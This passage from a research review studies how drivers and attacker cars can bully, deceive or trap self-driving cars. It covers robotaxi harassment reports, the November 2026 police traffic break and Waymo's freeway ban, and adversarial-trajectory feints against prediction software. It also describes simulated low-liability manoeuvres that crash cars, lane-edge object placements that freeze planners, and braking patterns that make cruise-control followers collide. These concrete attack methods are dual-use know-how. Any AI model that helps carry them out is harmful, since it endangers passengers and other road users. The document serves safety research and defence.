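That is about one gap in 38 instead of one in seven, so a statistically significant difference can mean either a constant nuisance or an occasional one.

Because a human drove the car, the experiment tested how people act when they believe a car is automated, but not what they learn from how a particular company's software behaves. The effect of that learning could be larger or smaller. Regular exposure might teach drivers that robotaxis always brake, as assumed in the game-theoretic argument, or that current ones yield less often than expected.

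Some people provoke cars that look driverless even when they gain nothing by it. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, filmed this in on-road studies, again with a hidden driver. They call it griefing, online gamers' word for harassing other players, and their examples range from playful to aggressive. The braking video in the survey about moral judgement was adapted from this work.

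Moore and colleagues present examples of griefing but don't measure how often it happens or compare self-driving cars with ordinary ones. The footage still matters for assessing the threat, because deterrents aimed at people who want to get somewhere faster may not work on someone who wants a reaction. A driver who brakes hard for fun, for example, accepts some risk of being hit from behind, which a driver bullying the car to save time would never do.

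### Early reports from the road

The first widely reported incidents happened in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its cars. The Arizona Republic published an account on 11 December 2018, and the New York Times followed. According to Stern, police had recorded more than 20 incidents. People threw rocks at the cars, swerved towards them, punctured a tyre and, in one case, pointed a gun.

Of these acts, only swerving counts as manipulation by driving, and its purpose is unclear from the reports. Not every attacker was in a car; one police report described a bike "swerving dangerously" at a Waymo van. All the cars had backup drivers who could have taken over. Most of the other acts were simply hostile. Throwing a rock at a car, for example, doesn't exploit its decision rules or save the thrower any time.

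In 2019 Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber's self-driving unit, described behaviour much closer to bullying. He said that other drivers followed the company's cars closely and sometimes didn't let them take their turn at four-way stops. He thought people felt free to push harder because, as Gizmodo quotes him, "we won't take a position on it, or we'll allow it". He said they did this even though the cars were filming them.

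Meyhofer's account is the clearest early statement that drivers on public roads were taking advantage of a self-driving car's restraint, but it is a company's account of its own cars and gives no count of incidents. When a self-driving car hesitates at a four-way stop, other drivers may go first only because someone has to move. Distinguishing this from deliberate exploitation would require comparing how drivers respond to the car with how they respond to an equally slow human driver.

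Both reports concern test fleets from before 2020. Waymo's service now provides more than half a million trips a week, so other drivers have far more opportunities to learn how its cars behave and take advantage of them. Robotaxis can also get stuck without an attacker, so anyone counting deliberate blockades would first have to rule out such cases. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* mentions a passenger who reported spending 50 minutes stuck behind a cluster of other Waymo cars.

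### The police traffic break of November 2026

The best-documented case of several drivers confining a robotaxi involved the police. In November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area so that workers could clear debris. In a traffic break, as Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a stretch of empty road opens ahead.

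Human drivers usually understand and stay back, but a driverless Waymo did not stay back. In Potter's account, it approached the line of held traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the opening before the car could get through, and the Waymo then moved back into the lane with the other traffic.

Other reports describe bolder driving. According to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026), the car tried to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane, then tried to steer round one that swerved in front of it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) says the car came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point turned on its indicator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that it briefly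 drove onto the shoulder.

The reports disagree about the date. Potter gives Friday 6 November. Maxwell, writing on 11 November, says the car was filmed on Tuesday 10 November, and Barmann also places the incident early that week. Rivers says it happened a day after three Waymo cars drove into a work zone. Potter's second article, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that entry to 5 November, but Waymo's recall papers record three cars entering a work zone on 9 November. If Rivers and the recall papers refer to the same three cars, the traffic break was on 10 November. That date has somewhat more support, although Maxwell may have taken it from the day a television station posted the video.

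The incident complicates the view that self-driving cars back off from everyone. This car came to a line of stopped vehicles and looked for a way past. Its behaviour fits a planner that weighs progress against danger. While the gap was clear, driving through it offered progress at little apparent risk. Once a patrol car filled the gap, the same path would have led to a collision, and the car fell back.

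The officers therefore relied on the car's restraint, as a bully does, even though it had driven assertively a moment earlier. They needed only to be confident that the car would not drive into them, and did not need to know anything about Waymo's software. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with the company before or after the incident, and the officers improvised the block.

Weaving alone was not enough with the Waymo, and multiple police officers also had to use their cars as a barrier. They might not have had to do this with human drivers. Hogan recalls seeing one officer control six lanes of traffic with a single car, which works because drivers recognise the police and understand what they want.

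Private drivers could copy the movements but would lack the officers' legal authority. An attacker might also want a crash instead of a safe stop. The Chandler, Uber and I-280 reports do not describe private drivers working together to make a self-driving car crash. But news reports are a poor guide to how often that happens, because people who stage a collision have good reason to make it look like an accident.

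### The freeway ban and the recalls

The California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept serving surface streets.

The department imposed the ban mainly because driverless cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working, not because of the viral video. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" on those grounds in a statement quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department also cited the traffic break and said the incidents had occurred despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incursions in May.

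On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers reports that the recall papers list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The last three came after a software update on 6 November, which was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo has no full remedy ready, so it has kept the cars off freeways.

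The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall by 6 November. Neither recall is about drivers exploiting the cars.

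However, the conditions for lifting the ban are relevant to exploitation. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. A car that drops back whenever another vehicle weaves across its path would respond correctly to a police traffic break, but any private driver could also slow it down by weaving. To prevent this, the software has to recognise whether the weaving vehicle is a police car.

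## Can a driver make the car expect something that will not happen?

Movements other than weaving can also make a self-driving car react to something that won't happen. In simulations, researchers have slightly altered one car's path and made prediction software forecast lane changes and braking that never came. They have also made it miss a lane change that did happen. The known cases on public roads are crashes in which nobody seems to have been trying to deceive the car.

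### From movement to intention

Waymo's *VectorNet* (2020) gives the probability that another car will merge into the lane as an example of what a self-driving car has to estimate. Byun and Kong's *DNC-IMM* (2026) describes a program that estimates how likely a nearby car on a motorway is to stay in its lane, move left or move right. At each step, the program checks how well each possibility fits the car's latest position and speed, then updates the probabilities. A neural network adjusts the calculation using the car's acceleration, its place in the lane, the gaps around it and its movement over the past second.

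On recordings of German motorways, the program scored 0.97 out of 1 at predicting lane changes one second before a car crossed the lane line, 0.96 at two seconds and 0.88 at three. The score penalises both missed lane changes and false alarms. A planner that reacts earlier must therefore rely on less accurate predictions.

An example with made-up numbers shows how a driver can exploit this. Suppose 5% of the cars in the next lane are about to cut in. One of them drifts towards the lane line, which is 20 times likelier if a cut-in is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by 20:

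$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 20 = \frac{20}{19}, \qquad P(\text{cut-in}\mid\text{drift}) = \frac{20}{20+19} \approx 51\%$$

The planner may brake well before the probability of a cut-in reaches 50%. If the penalty is 3 for braking and 10 for failing to brake for a real cut-in, braking has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability is above 30%. A driver who drifts with no intention of changing lanes triggers the same braking, because the sensors record the same movement as in a real cut-in.

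This feint works because most drivers who drift like that are about to cut in. Suppose drivers drift this way before 60% of cut-ins and 3% of the time otherwise, which gives the ratio of 20. If feints became common enough to raise the 3% to 9%, the ratio would fall to 6.7 and the probability of a cut-in after a drift would fall to 26%. Software retrained on that traffic would no longer brake for the drift alone, so it would brake later for real cut-ins.

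### Searching for a misleading path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the movements that most mislead prediction software. Their program takes a recorded path of an ordinary car, shifts its points slightly and feeds the result to a predictor. The program then measures how far the forecast is from what the car actually does next and adjusts the shifts to increase the error. It repeats this up to 100 times.

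If the program has access to the predictor's internal workings, it calculates which shifts increase the error fastest. Otherwise, it tries ten altered paths at a time and moves them towards the best one found so far. Both methods worked about equally well, so an attacker would need to query the predictor but would not need to know how it works.

The altered path must also be one a real car could drive. No point may move more than 1 m, the farthest a 1.7 m wide car can move from the centre of a 3.7 m lane without leaving it. Speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the recordings. If an alteration breaks a limit, the program shrinks it until it fits.

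These limits still allow some rough driving. In Apolloscape, one of the urban datasets, they allow acceleration or braking of up to 9.9 m/s², as hard as an emergency stop.

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors. FQA uses only past positions, GRIP++ adds the direction a car is facing, and Trajectron++ adds speed and acceleration and can also use a map. They took 100 test scenes from each of three datasets: Apolloscape and nuScenes, which cover urban driving, and NGSIM, which covers highways.

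Across all combinations, the attack raised the average forecast error by 167% and the error at the end of the forecast by 150%. In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved by an average of more than 1.85 m (half a lane width) in the direction the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues consider a shift of that size likely to change how the car drives.

Those figures are for a single forecast, but a self-driving car makes new forecasts several times a second. On Apolloscape, 54% of attacks passed the half-lane mark when they had to mislead one forecast, but only 22% did when they had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. When the program could move the path by at most 0.2 m, 27% of single-forecast attacks still passed the mark.

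A predictor that is accurate in normal traffic can still make large errors under attack. On the highway recordings, the average error was 2.3 m for Trajectron++ and 7.3 m for GRIP++, but under attack both were off by more than 9 m. Maps helped, because an attacker can't change the shape of the road by driving differently. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had 31% less error under attack with a map than without one.

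An attacker who can't query a company's software might practise on a public predictor instead. Paths designed to fool one predictor increased the error of another in 90% of cases, but the effect was often much weaker. For example, paths designed for the predictors FQA or GRIP++ produced only about 16% as much error in a third predictor, Trajectron++.

### False expectations and hidden intentions

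Zhang and colleagues also examined how a self-driving car would respond to the errors in individual scenes. In one, the attacker car drives straight alongside the self-driving car, staying within 0.5 m of the attacker's original path. The forecast of the attacker's path shifts sideways by 1.27 m on average, up from 0.18 m, and looks like a lane change. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the self-driving car would try to brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than an emergency stop, and a car behind might hit it. The team then reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, and the self-driving car braked.

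In the faked braking case, the attacker car is about 10 m ahead and stays in its lane, but varies its speed. The software predicts that the attacker car will slow down. At one point the predicted path is only half as long as before, and the planner slows the self-driving car to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

In the third case, the attacker car really is moving into the self-driving car's lane, but its altered path makes the software forecast that it will go straight. The self-driving car recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would. At 50 km/h, it travels about 35 m in that time.

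A driver can create a false expectation by supplying the evidence that normally comes before a manoeuvre, or hide an intention by withholding it. In the Bayesian example, 40% of cut-ins come without an early drift, and the absence of a drift lowers the estimated chance of a cut-in from 5% to 2%. A driver who cuts in without drifting first therefore does so when the software rates a cut-in as less likely than usual.

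A driver who creates a false expectation makes the car brake for nothing, which delays its passengers and endangers them mainly if someone is following closely. A driver who hides an intention leaves the car less time to avoid a crash. The first tactic would therefore be more useful to a driver in a hurry, and the second to someone who wants a collision.

Changing the braking threshold can't solve both problems. If the planner in the example waited for a probability of 60% instead of 30%, it would no longer brake for the drift alone, but it would also respond later to drivers who really were cutting in.

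### What the defences cost

The altered paths often involved frequent changes in acceleration, so Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that target this pattern. One adds random disturbances to paths during training. The other smooths each path by averaging three positions in a row. They tested each defence against an attacker who knew about it and planned around it.

Using both defences in training cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. In the fake lane change, they reduced the deceleration from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking. Smoothing worked well against the faked braking. Neither defence helped much with the hidden lane change, because that path was already smooth.

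The team also built a detector that flags paths with unusually variable acceleration, so that the software could smooth only those. It caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one path in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.3% of the flagged paths would be attacks. Smoothing only the flagged paths reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the error without an attack by 6%.

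### Newer attacks and the difficulty of driving them

The three predictors date from 2019 and 2020, and newer attack research still partly relies on them. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticise the paths from the 2022 gradient-based search as unrealistic and present a method that needs less information. It requires checking only whether an altered path fooled the predictor, not by how much. The method starts with a path that fools the predictor and moves it gradually closer to the original, checking that it still works.

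Shifts of less than 0.45 m made a car appear to be starting a different manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of attempts. But the predictors tested include GRIP++ and Trajectron++, so the result is weak evidence about current commercial software. Finding these shifts can take up to 1,000 rounds of queries, which is practical with a copy of the predictor but not with a car on the road.

Yu, Han and colleagues, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, point out that it is hard to steer a real car precisely along a precalculated path, and that the attack's effect fades over time. They instead place objects beside a parked car to corrupt the lidar readings, which is sensor tampering rather than manipulation by driving. A human driver could still make a crude feint, such as an obvious drift, but the measured success rates are for precisely calculated paths.

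### Wrong forecasts on real roads

Two robotaxi crashes show that ordinary driving can accidentally give a self-driving car a false expectation. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car that had approached slowly from the side, and nobody was hurt. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed down and steered right because it expected the car to continue, but the car stopped to let it pass.

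Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says that at speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could then choose a path based on that prediction and be unable to correct it in time. If the prediction had been less confident, the software might have kept another path open in case the vehicle stopped. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

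The other crash involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. In June 2022, one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic when another vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the vehicle would turn right into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked. The other vehicle went straight and hit the robotaxi.

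Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns and said a software update in July 2022 would prevent a repeat. The companies have replaced the software involved in both crashes. There is no sign that either driver meant to mislead the robotaxi, but the sensors would have recorded the same movements if they had.

### Bad forecasts and bad plans

A self-driving car can also forecast another car's movement correctly and still choose an unsafe path. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found both this failure and wrong forecasts in end-to-end driving systems newer than the predictors in the 2022 study. They took real urban scenes from nuScenes and replaced one background car's path with a more aggressive one, in which it cut in or tailgated, for example.

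A generative model trained on human driving proposed the new paths, and a simulation of the car's physics ruled out impossible ones. The program favoured paths that stayed on the road and came close to the self-driving car without hitting anything. It repeated the search five times, each time starting from the best paths so far. It then turned the scene into realistic video from six cameras. It discarded any scene in which the self-driving car would have crashed if it had followed its original recorded path.

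The resulting 156 scenes provided 6,115 moments for testing four systems. The table shows how often a system's planned path would have hit something, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. The normal scenes are also computer-generated video, so the difference doesn't come from the rendering.

| System | Normal scenes | Scenes with an attacker car | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 times |
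| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 times |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 times |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 times |

Scenes that made one system fail often made others fail too. Erratic driving alone rarely caused a failure. In a smaller test on 20 scenes, UniAD failed at 6.17% of moments with the full search but at only 0.13% when the program no longer scored the paths.

Xu and colleagues then reviewed some of the failures of UniAD and SparseDrive by hand and found wrong forecasts in some of them. UniAD predicted that a car in the right-hand lane would turn right, probably because cars in that lane usually did so in its training data. The car was overtaking, and UniAD didn't yield. Cruise's software had made a similar mistake three years earlier, when it predicted from a vehicle's lane that the vehicle would turn.

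In other cases the system made a reasonable forecast but a poor plan. SparseDrive predicted that a car would overtake on the left and still planned a left turn. While one car was overtaking UniAD on the left, UniAD planned a path into another vehicle on its right. A better predictor wouldn't fix these failures, and an attacker might be able to cause them without a feint, just by crowding the car. Xu and colleagues don't say how common each kind of failure was.

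Their collision rates also count plans that would have led to a collision, not actual crashes, because the systems planned from fixed video and never carried out their plans. A car on the road keeps replanning, so it might correct a bad plan before hitting anything, or its first move might make matters worse. Only closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on its plans, could show which happens more often. The tests also covered only research systems that use cameras, without lidar or the kind of separate safety check that Waymo uses. The attacker cars drove aggressively, but driving that breaks no traffic rule can also cause crashes.

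### Turn signals

A false turn signal wouldn't mislead many research predictors, because they don't use turn signals. None of the three in the 2022 study uses them, and neither does the program by Byun and Kong. Autoware's *map based prediction*, documentation for an older version of the open-source driving system, describes judging lane changes by a car's distance from the lane boundaries and its sideways speed. Drivers often change lanes without signalling, so a predictor can't depend on turn signals.

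Companies don't publish how much weight their planners give to turn signals. An end-to-end network could learn to respond to a flashing indicator even if nobody designed it to. No published experiment seems to have tested false signalling against a self-driving car. Zhang et al. and Li et al. changed only the car's path. Xu et al. generated their videos from road maps and boxes marking each vehicle, which don't specify whether an indicator is on.

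The Bayesian example suggests that such an experiment should test false signals both with and without a convincing movement. Suppose drivers signal before half of all cut-ins and have an indicator on 5% of the time when they aren't cutting in, often because they forgot to turn it off. A signal raises the probability of a cut-in from 5% to 34%, just above the braking threshold. If the car signals but doesn't drift, and the two clues are independent, the probability falls to 18%. A false signal might therefore work only with a convincing movement. A signal alone would be stronger evidence if drivers rarely left their indicators on by mistake.

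### When the deceiver is also automated

A self-driving car could also deceive and manipulate another through the way it drives. Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin (2024) call this an "interaction attack" in *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour*. The target's sensors and software work as designed, but the attacker provokes a series of predictable reactions that lead the target into danger.

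Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described how a mongoose fights a snake. The mongoose makes feints that provoke the snake to strike, until the snake is in a position where the mongoose can bite it. Fossa and colleagues borrow this example and contrast it with bullying, which exploits a car's reaction only for a moment.

In one simulation, an automated car tries to overtake another automated car, the attacker, on a two-lane road. The overtaking car accelerates for four seconds and, if it hasn't got past, brakes for four seconds to drop back behind, then repeats the cycle. The attacker speeds up and slows down with it to keep it in the oncoming lane. The overtaking car escapes if it gets more than 6 m ahead or behind within 20 seconds, the time assumed before oncoming traffic arrives.

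When the attacker could only copy the other car's last observed acceleration, it reacted too late and the other car escaped. But when it knew the four-second rule and prepared for each switch one second ahead, it kept the other car trapped, even though that car could change its acceleration faster.

The result shows the value of knowing a car's decision rule, but the rule was simple and invented, and no commercial system was tested. The attacker also never pretended to start a different manoeuvre, so this wasn't a feint in the usual sense. The overtaking car went wrong because its rule didn't account for a driver trying to block it.

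Automation would also remove one obstacle to the attacks on trajectory prediction. A person can't easily follow a calculated path to within a few tenths of a metre, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could have software drive the attacking car. The attacker would still need access to the target car's predictor, or to a substitute similar enough that the same path causes wrong predictions in both.

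## Can lawful-looking driving cause a crash or a standstill?

A driver may be able to make a self-driving car crash or stop while appearing to drive lawfully. In simulations, researchers have made self-driving cars crash into vehicles, people and walls by using an attacker car that kept to the speed limit, stayed on its own side of the road and hit nothing. They have also found that harmless-looking cars and objects can make a self-driving car stop permanently on a clear road. Most of these tests used open-source driving software that is now several years old.

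### Searching for manoeuvres that keep the attacker safe

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes Acero, a program that searches for such crashes in the CARLA simulator. It drives one attacker car near one self-driving car. The attacker knows which software the self-driving car runs and can measure the car's speed and position. After rehearsing in simulation, the attacker repeats the manoeuvre on the road, either by hand or with an automated car.

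The search needs a definition of failure. Song and colleagues used standards from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to write seven requirements. A self-driving car should:

- stay in its lane
- keep out of areas closed to it, such as pavements
- follow the car ahead safely
- react to stationary obstacles
- react to vehicles that cut in
- react to oncoming vehicles that stray into its path
- react to pedestrians, cyclists, animals and other moving objects.

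For the lane and the closed areas, Acero measures how far the car is from the place it must not enter. For the other requirements it uses a score based on time to collision:

$$\rho = \text{TTC} - \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the time the car needs to stop under full braking. In the car-following tests, it also includes a human driver's reaction time. If the car needs 3 seconds to stop and the time to collision is 5 seconds, the score is 2. A score below zero means the car has failed the requirement.

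The attacker car has seven limits of its own. It must:

- obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits
- never drive on the wrong side of the road
- never brake and accelerate at the same time
- never use more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering
- never hit another vehicle
- keep a safe distance from the car ahead
- keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

At each step, Acero divides the area the attacker car can reach into a grid and tries one command for each square. It discards commands that break a limit. Of the rest, it keeps the one that lowers the self-driving car's score the most. If several do equally well, it picks the one that leaves the two cars closest together. On the next step, it tries only the squares in the direction that worked before.

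After each trial command, Acero restores the scene by restarting it and replaying every earlier command. Moving the cars back isn't enough, because driving software keeps a memory of recent camera frames. One attempt took about four minutes against one of the tested systems and nine against the other.

### What the search found

Song and colleagues tested openpilot 0.8.6, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises, and Autoware 1.14.0, which is meant to drive without supervision in limited areas. They tested each requirement 500 times in a bare scene and 500 times with extra traffic and varied weather, for a total of 7,000 tests across 14 scenes. The table shows how many tests ended in failure.

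| Requirement | Software | Bare scene | Extra traffic and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 63 | 38 |
| Follow safely | openpilot | 40 | 78 |
| Keep out of closed areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary obstacles | Autoware | 8 | 6 |
| Cut-ins | Autoware | 42 | 15 |
| Oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 9 | 13 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others | Autoware | 17 | 12 |

Acero found 219 attacks on openpilot and 122 on Autoware. The team grouped them into 28 kinds by the shape of the attacker's path. In 73.3% of the attacks, the self-driving car hit a third vehicle, a person or an object. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything, so every successful attack on Autoware ended in a collision.

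Overall, 4.9% of the searches succeeded, but this is not the chance that an ordinary encounter goes wrong. When the team switched off the score and let the attacker car choose any command within its limits, attacks succeeded about 3.5 times less often.

The limits also make attacks harder. With them, about 8% of the bare-scene tests ended in a crash, compared with 24 of 100 car-following tests and 27 of 100 cut-in tests without them. But those crashes were between the self-driving car and the attacker car, which a careful attacker wants to avoid.

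Four members of the team searched the driving logs for causes and found that in 13 of the 28 kinds of attack, the attacker car blocked the self-driving car's view of something until about a second before the crash. In scenes without extra traffic, trucks carried out 33 of the 40 successful attacks on car-following and all 17 involving pedestrians and cyclists, probably because trucks block more of the view. The pattern was weaker in scenes with extra traffic.

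In ten other kinds, the software could detect the danger but misjudged it. In one of these, a stopped police car stood in Autoware's path. The attacker car began to change lanes and then turned back, a feint like those in the research on trajectory prediction. Autoware detected both vehicles correctly, but it transferred the attacker car's predicted path to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would move out of the way, and drove into it.

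The last five kinds, all against Autoware, came from the planner. One worked because a setting that makes the car slow down for obstacles ahead was off by default. When the team turned that setting on and repeated the attack, the car braked in time.

### Hiding a bend for one second

In the simplest case, openpilot follows the attacker's car towards a bend, starting at 36 km/h. The attacker brakes, so openpilot brakes too. The attacker then speeds up and follows the road to the right. Openpilot doesn't recognise the bend, drives straight on over the pavement and hits a concrete wall.

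The attacker car had blocked openpilot's view for only about a second. That was enough because this version of openpilot used only a few past camera frames, so it kept no lasting record of the road ahead. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier, remembered it and slowed down while the view was blocked.

This attack exploits software that keeps driving when it can no longer detect where the road goes, whereas bullying exploits caution. A car with a stored map of the road would have the bend's location without having to detect it.

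### How lawful are the manoeuvres?

Song and colleagues call these attacks "low liability", meaning that the attacker doesn't break a chosen set of traffic laws. The set contains only two laws: obey signals and speed limits, and drive in the correct lane. The researchers chose these laws because they are much the same everywhere and breaking them often causes crashes. They say users can extend the set to match local rules.

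Acero's limits on the attacker car leave out much of ordinary traffic law. Acero controls the car's throttle, brakes and steering but not its indicators, so the car never has to signal before changing lanes. The limits also allow it to brake for no reason or weave within its lane, and they don't require it to drive with reasonable care.

In one attack, openpilot is driving on a wet motorway with the sun overhead. The attacker car moves sharply into a patch of glare directly in front of it, and openpilot swerves into the barrier. The attacker car stays within all seven limits, but a police officer who saw the manoeuvre might well call it careless or dangerous driving.

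An attacker who avoids contact can still be responsible for a crash. Acero produces a complete list of the commands for each attack, and finding that list on a driver's computer would be strong evidence of intent.

Repeated attempts would also look suspicious. Song and colleagues replayed one attack of each kind with random errors of up to 5% in every command, and only about a quarter of the replays worked. At that rate, an attacker would need about four attempts on average. One odd manoeuvre in front of a self-driving car may look like an accident, but four would be hard to explain, especially if the car's cameras recorded them.

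Song and colleagues take the same result as a sign that a human driver could carry out the attacks. But a person's errors may well exceed 5%, and traffic won't start from the same positions as in the simulator. Weather also affects the attacks, which worked 37% of the time against openpilot and 23% against Autoware when replayed in 14 kinds of weather.

### Stopping for harmless cars and objects

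A self-driving car can also fail by being too careful. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre although the way is clear. Their attacker may leave boxes or bicycles beside the road, walk near it, or drive a car. Leaving objects by the road is not manipulation by driving, but the same planning rules also govern how the self-driving car reacts to other cars.

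It is hard to decide when a stop is unnecessary. Wan and colleagues wrote rules that each describe a driving situation, the positions other objects may take, and what the car should do. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside that lane.

Their program, PlanFuzz, places objects at random and moves any that break the rule to the nearest permitted position. It runs the planner and measures how close the planner came to stopping. If the planner stops whenever the free width falls below 2.11 m, an arrangement that leaves 2.2 m is closer to causing a stop than one that leaves 2.6 m. PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and combines them, and tests the new ones.

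Wan and colleagues used a testing tool called PlanFuzz on the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware 1.14.0. They found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can leave the car stopped permanently, one can make it abandon a necessary lane change, and one can cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

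One of the Apollo flaws comes down to simple arithmetic. The planner keeps 0.4 m clear of any stationary object, and Apollo's default car is 2.11 m wide. If objects stand just outside both edges of a narrow 2.7 m lane, the planner calculates the free width as

$$2.7 - 2\times 0.4 = 1.9\ \text{m} < 2.11\ \text{m}$$

It decides that the lane is blocked, although nothing is in it. On a single-lane road, the car then stops and doesn't start again.

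Cars can trigger three of the nine flaws. The clearest example is Apollo's check before a lane change, which treats a nearby vehicle as being in the new lane if any part of it is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and a car 2.11 m wide is following Apollo in the middle of Apollo's own lane. The distance from the follower's side to the centre of the next lane is

$$3.5 - \frac{2.11}{2} \approx 2.4\ \text{m}$$

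Apollo therefore treats the follower as a car in the next lane and doesn't move into that lane, even if it is empty. In a simulation, this made Apollo miss its best route. A driver who kept following closely could in principle stop it from ever arriving, and an ordinary tailgater could cause the same problem unknowingly.

The team also tested one Autoware flaw with sensor data from a real car. They marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and manually drove a car with lidar along the lane. They then fed the recording to Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and output a decision to stop throughout. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although Autoware never controlled the car.

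Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The others come from cautious settings and assumptions about what other road users intend. A smaller safety margin would keep Apollo moving in the narrow lane but would also bring the car closer to real obstacles.

Later versions of Apollo have had problems of this kind too. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0.0 and found 520 cases in which the car crashed, got stuck or failed to complete its trip. They traced these to 15 causes and patched four of those causes without apparent side effects. The surrounding cars performed standard test manoeuvres and weren't designed as attackers, so a planner may fail in this way without anyone intending it.

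### Making the cars behind crash into each other

An attacker can also target cars that automate only their speed. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulated a line of four cars on a motorway with no room to change lanes. The attacker's car leads, and the three behind it use adaptive cruise control. The attacker succeeds if two of the followers collide and no car hits the attacker's.

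Each follower tries to keep a fixed distance $d$ from the car ahead. When it is close enough to be following, it sets its acceleration to

$$a = K_p\,(s-d) + K_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v)$$

where $s$ is the actual gap, $v$ is the follower's speed, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ determine how strongly it reacts. It responds only to the car directly ahead, so the last car in the line can't start braking until the one in front of it has slowed.

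In the team's earlier work, the attacker had to follow a fixed pattern of braking and accelerating. Here the attacker could choose any level of throttle or braking every six seconds, with smooth changes in between. The team used two methods to search for successful attacks. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a model of which choices are likely to work and uses it to pick the next one to try, found 1,594 when the line started from rest and 1,840 when the cars were already at speed. Cross-entropy sampling found 369 and 869.

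In the successful attacks at speed, the attacker car often pulled ahead, which gave it room and led the followers to speed up, and then braked hard. If nobody crashed, it repeated this. This wouldn't look as innocent as slowing down for a bend, because the attacker could brake at full force and had no traffic rules to obey.

The followers' target gap strongly affected how often attacks worked. They succeeded most often at 7 to 9 m and least often at 11 m or more. In the earlier tests with fixed patterns, gaps of 2 to 4 m mostly led to the attacker car being hit from behind.

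These gaps are all very short. A car at 25 m/s covers 7 m in 0.28 seconds, and even the largest gap tested, 15 m, takes only 0.75 seconds to cover at the lowest test speed. By comparison, the Intelligent Driver Model in the first example has a desired gap of 39.5 m at 25 m/s. The study therefore shows that following closely at a fixed distance is dangerous, but it provides little evidence about cruise control that leaves more room as speed rises. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend larger gaps and suggest adjusting them to speed.

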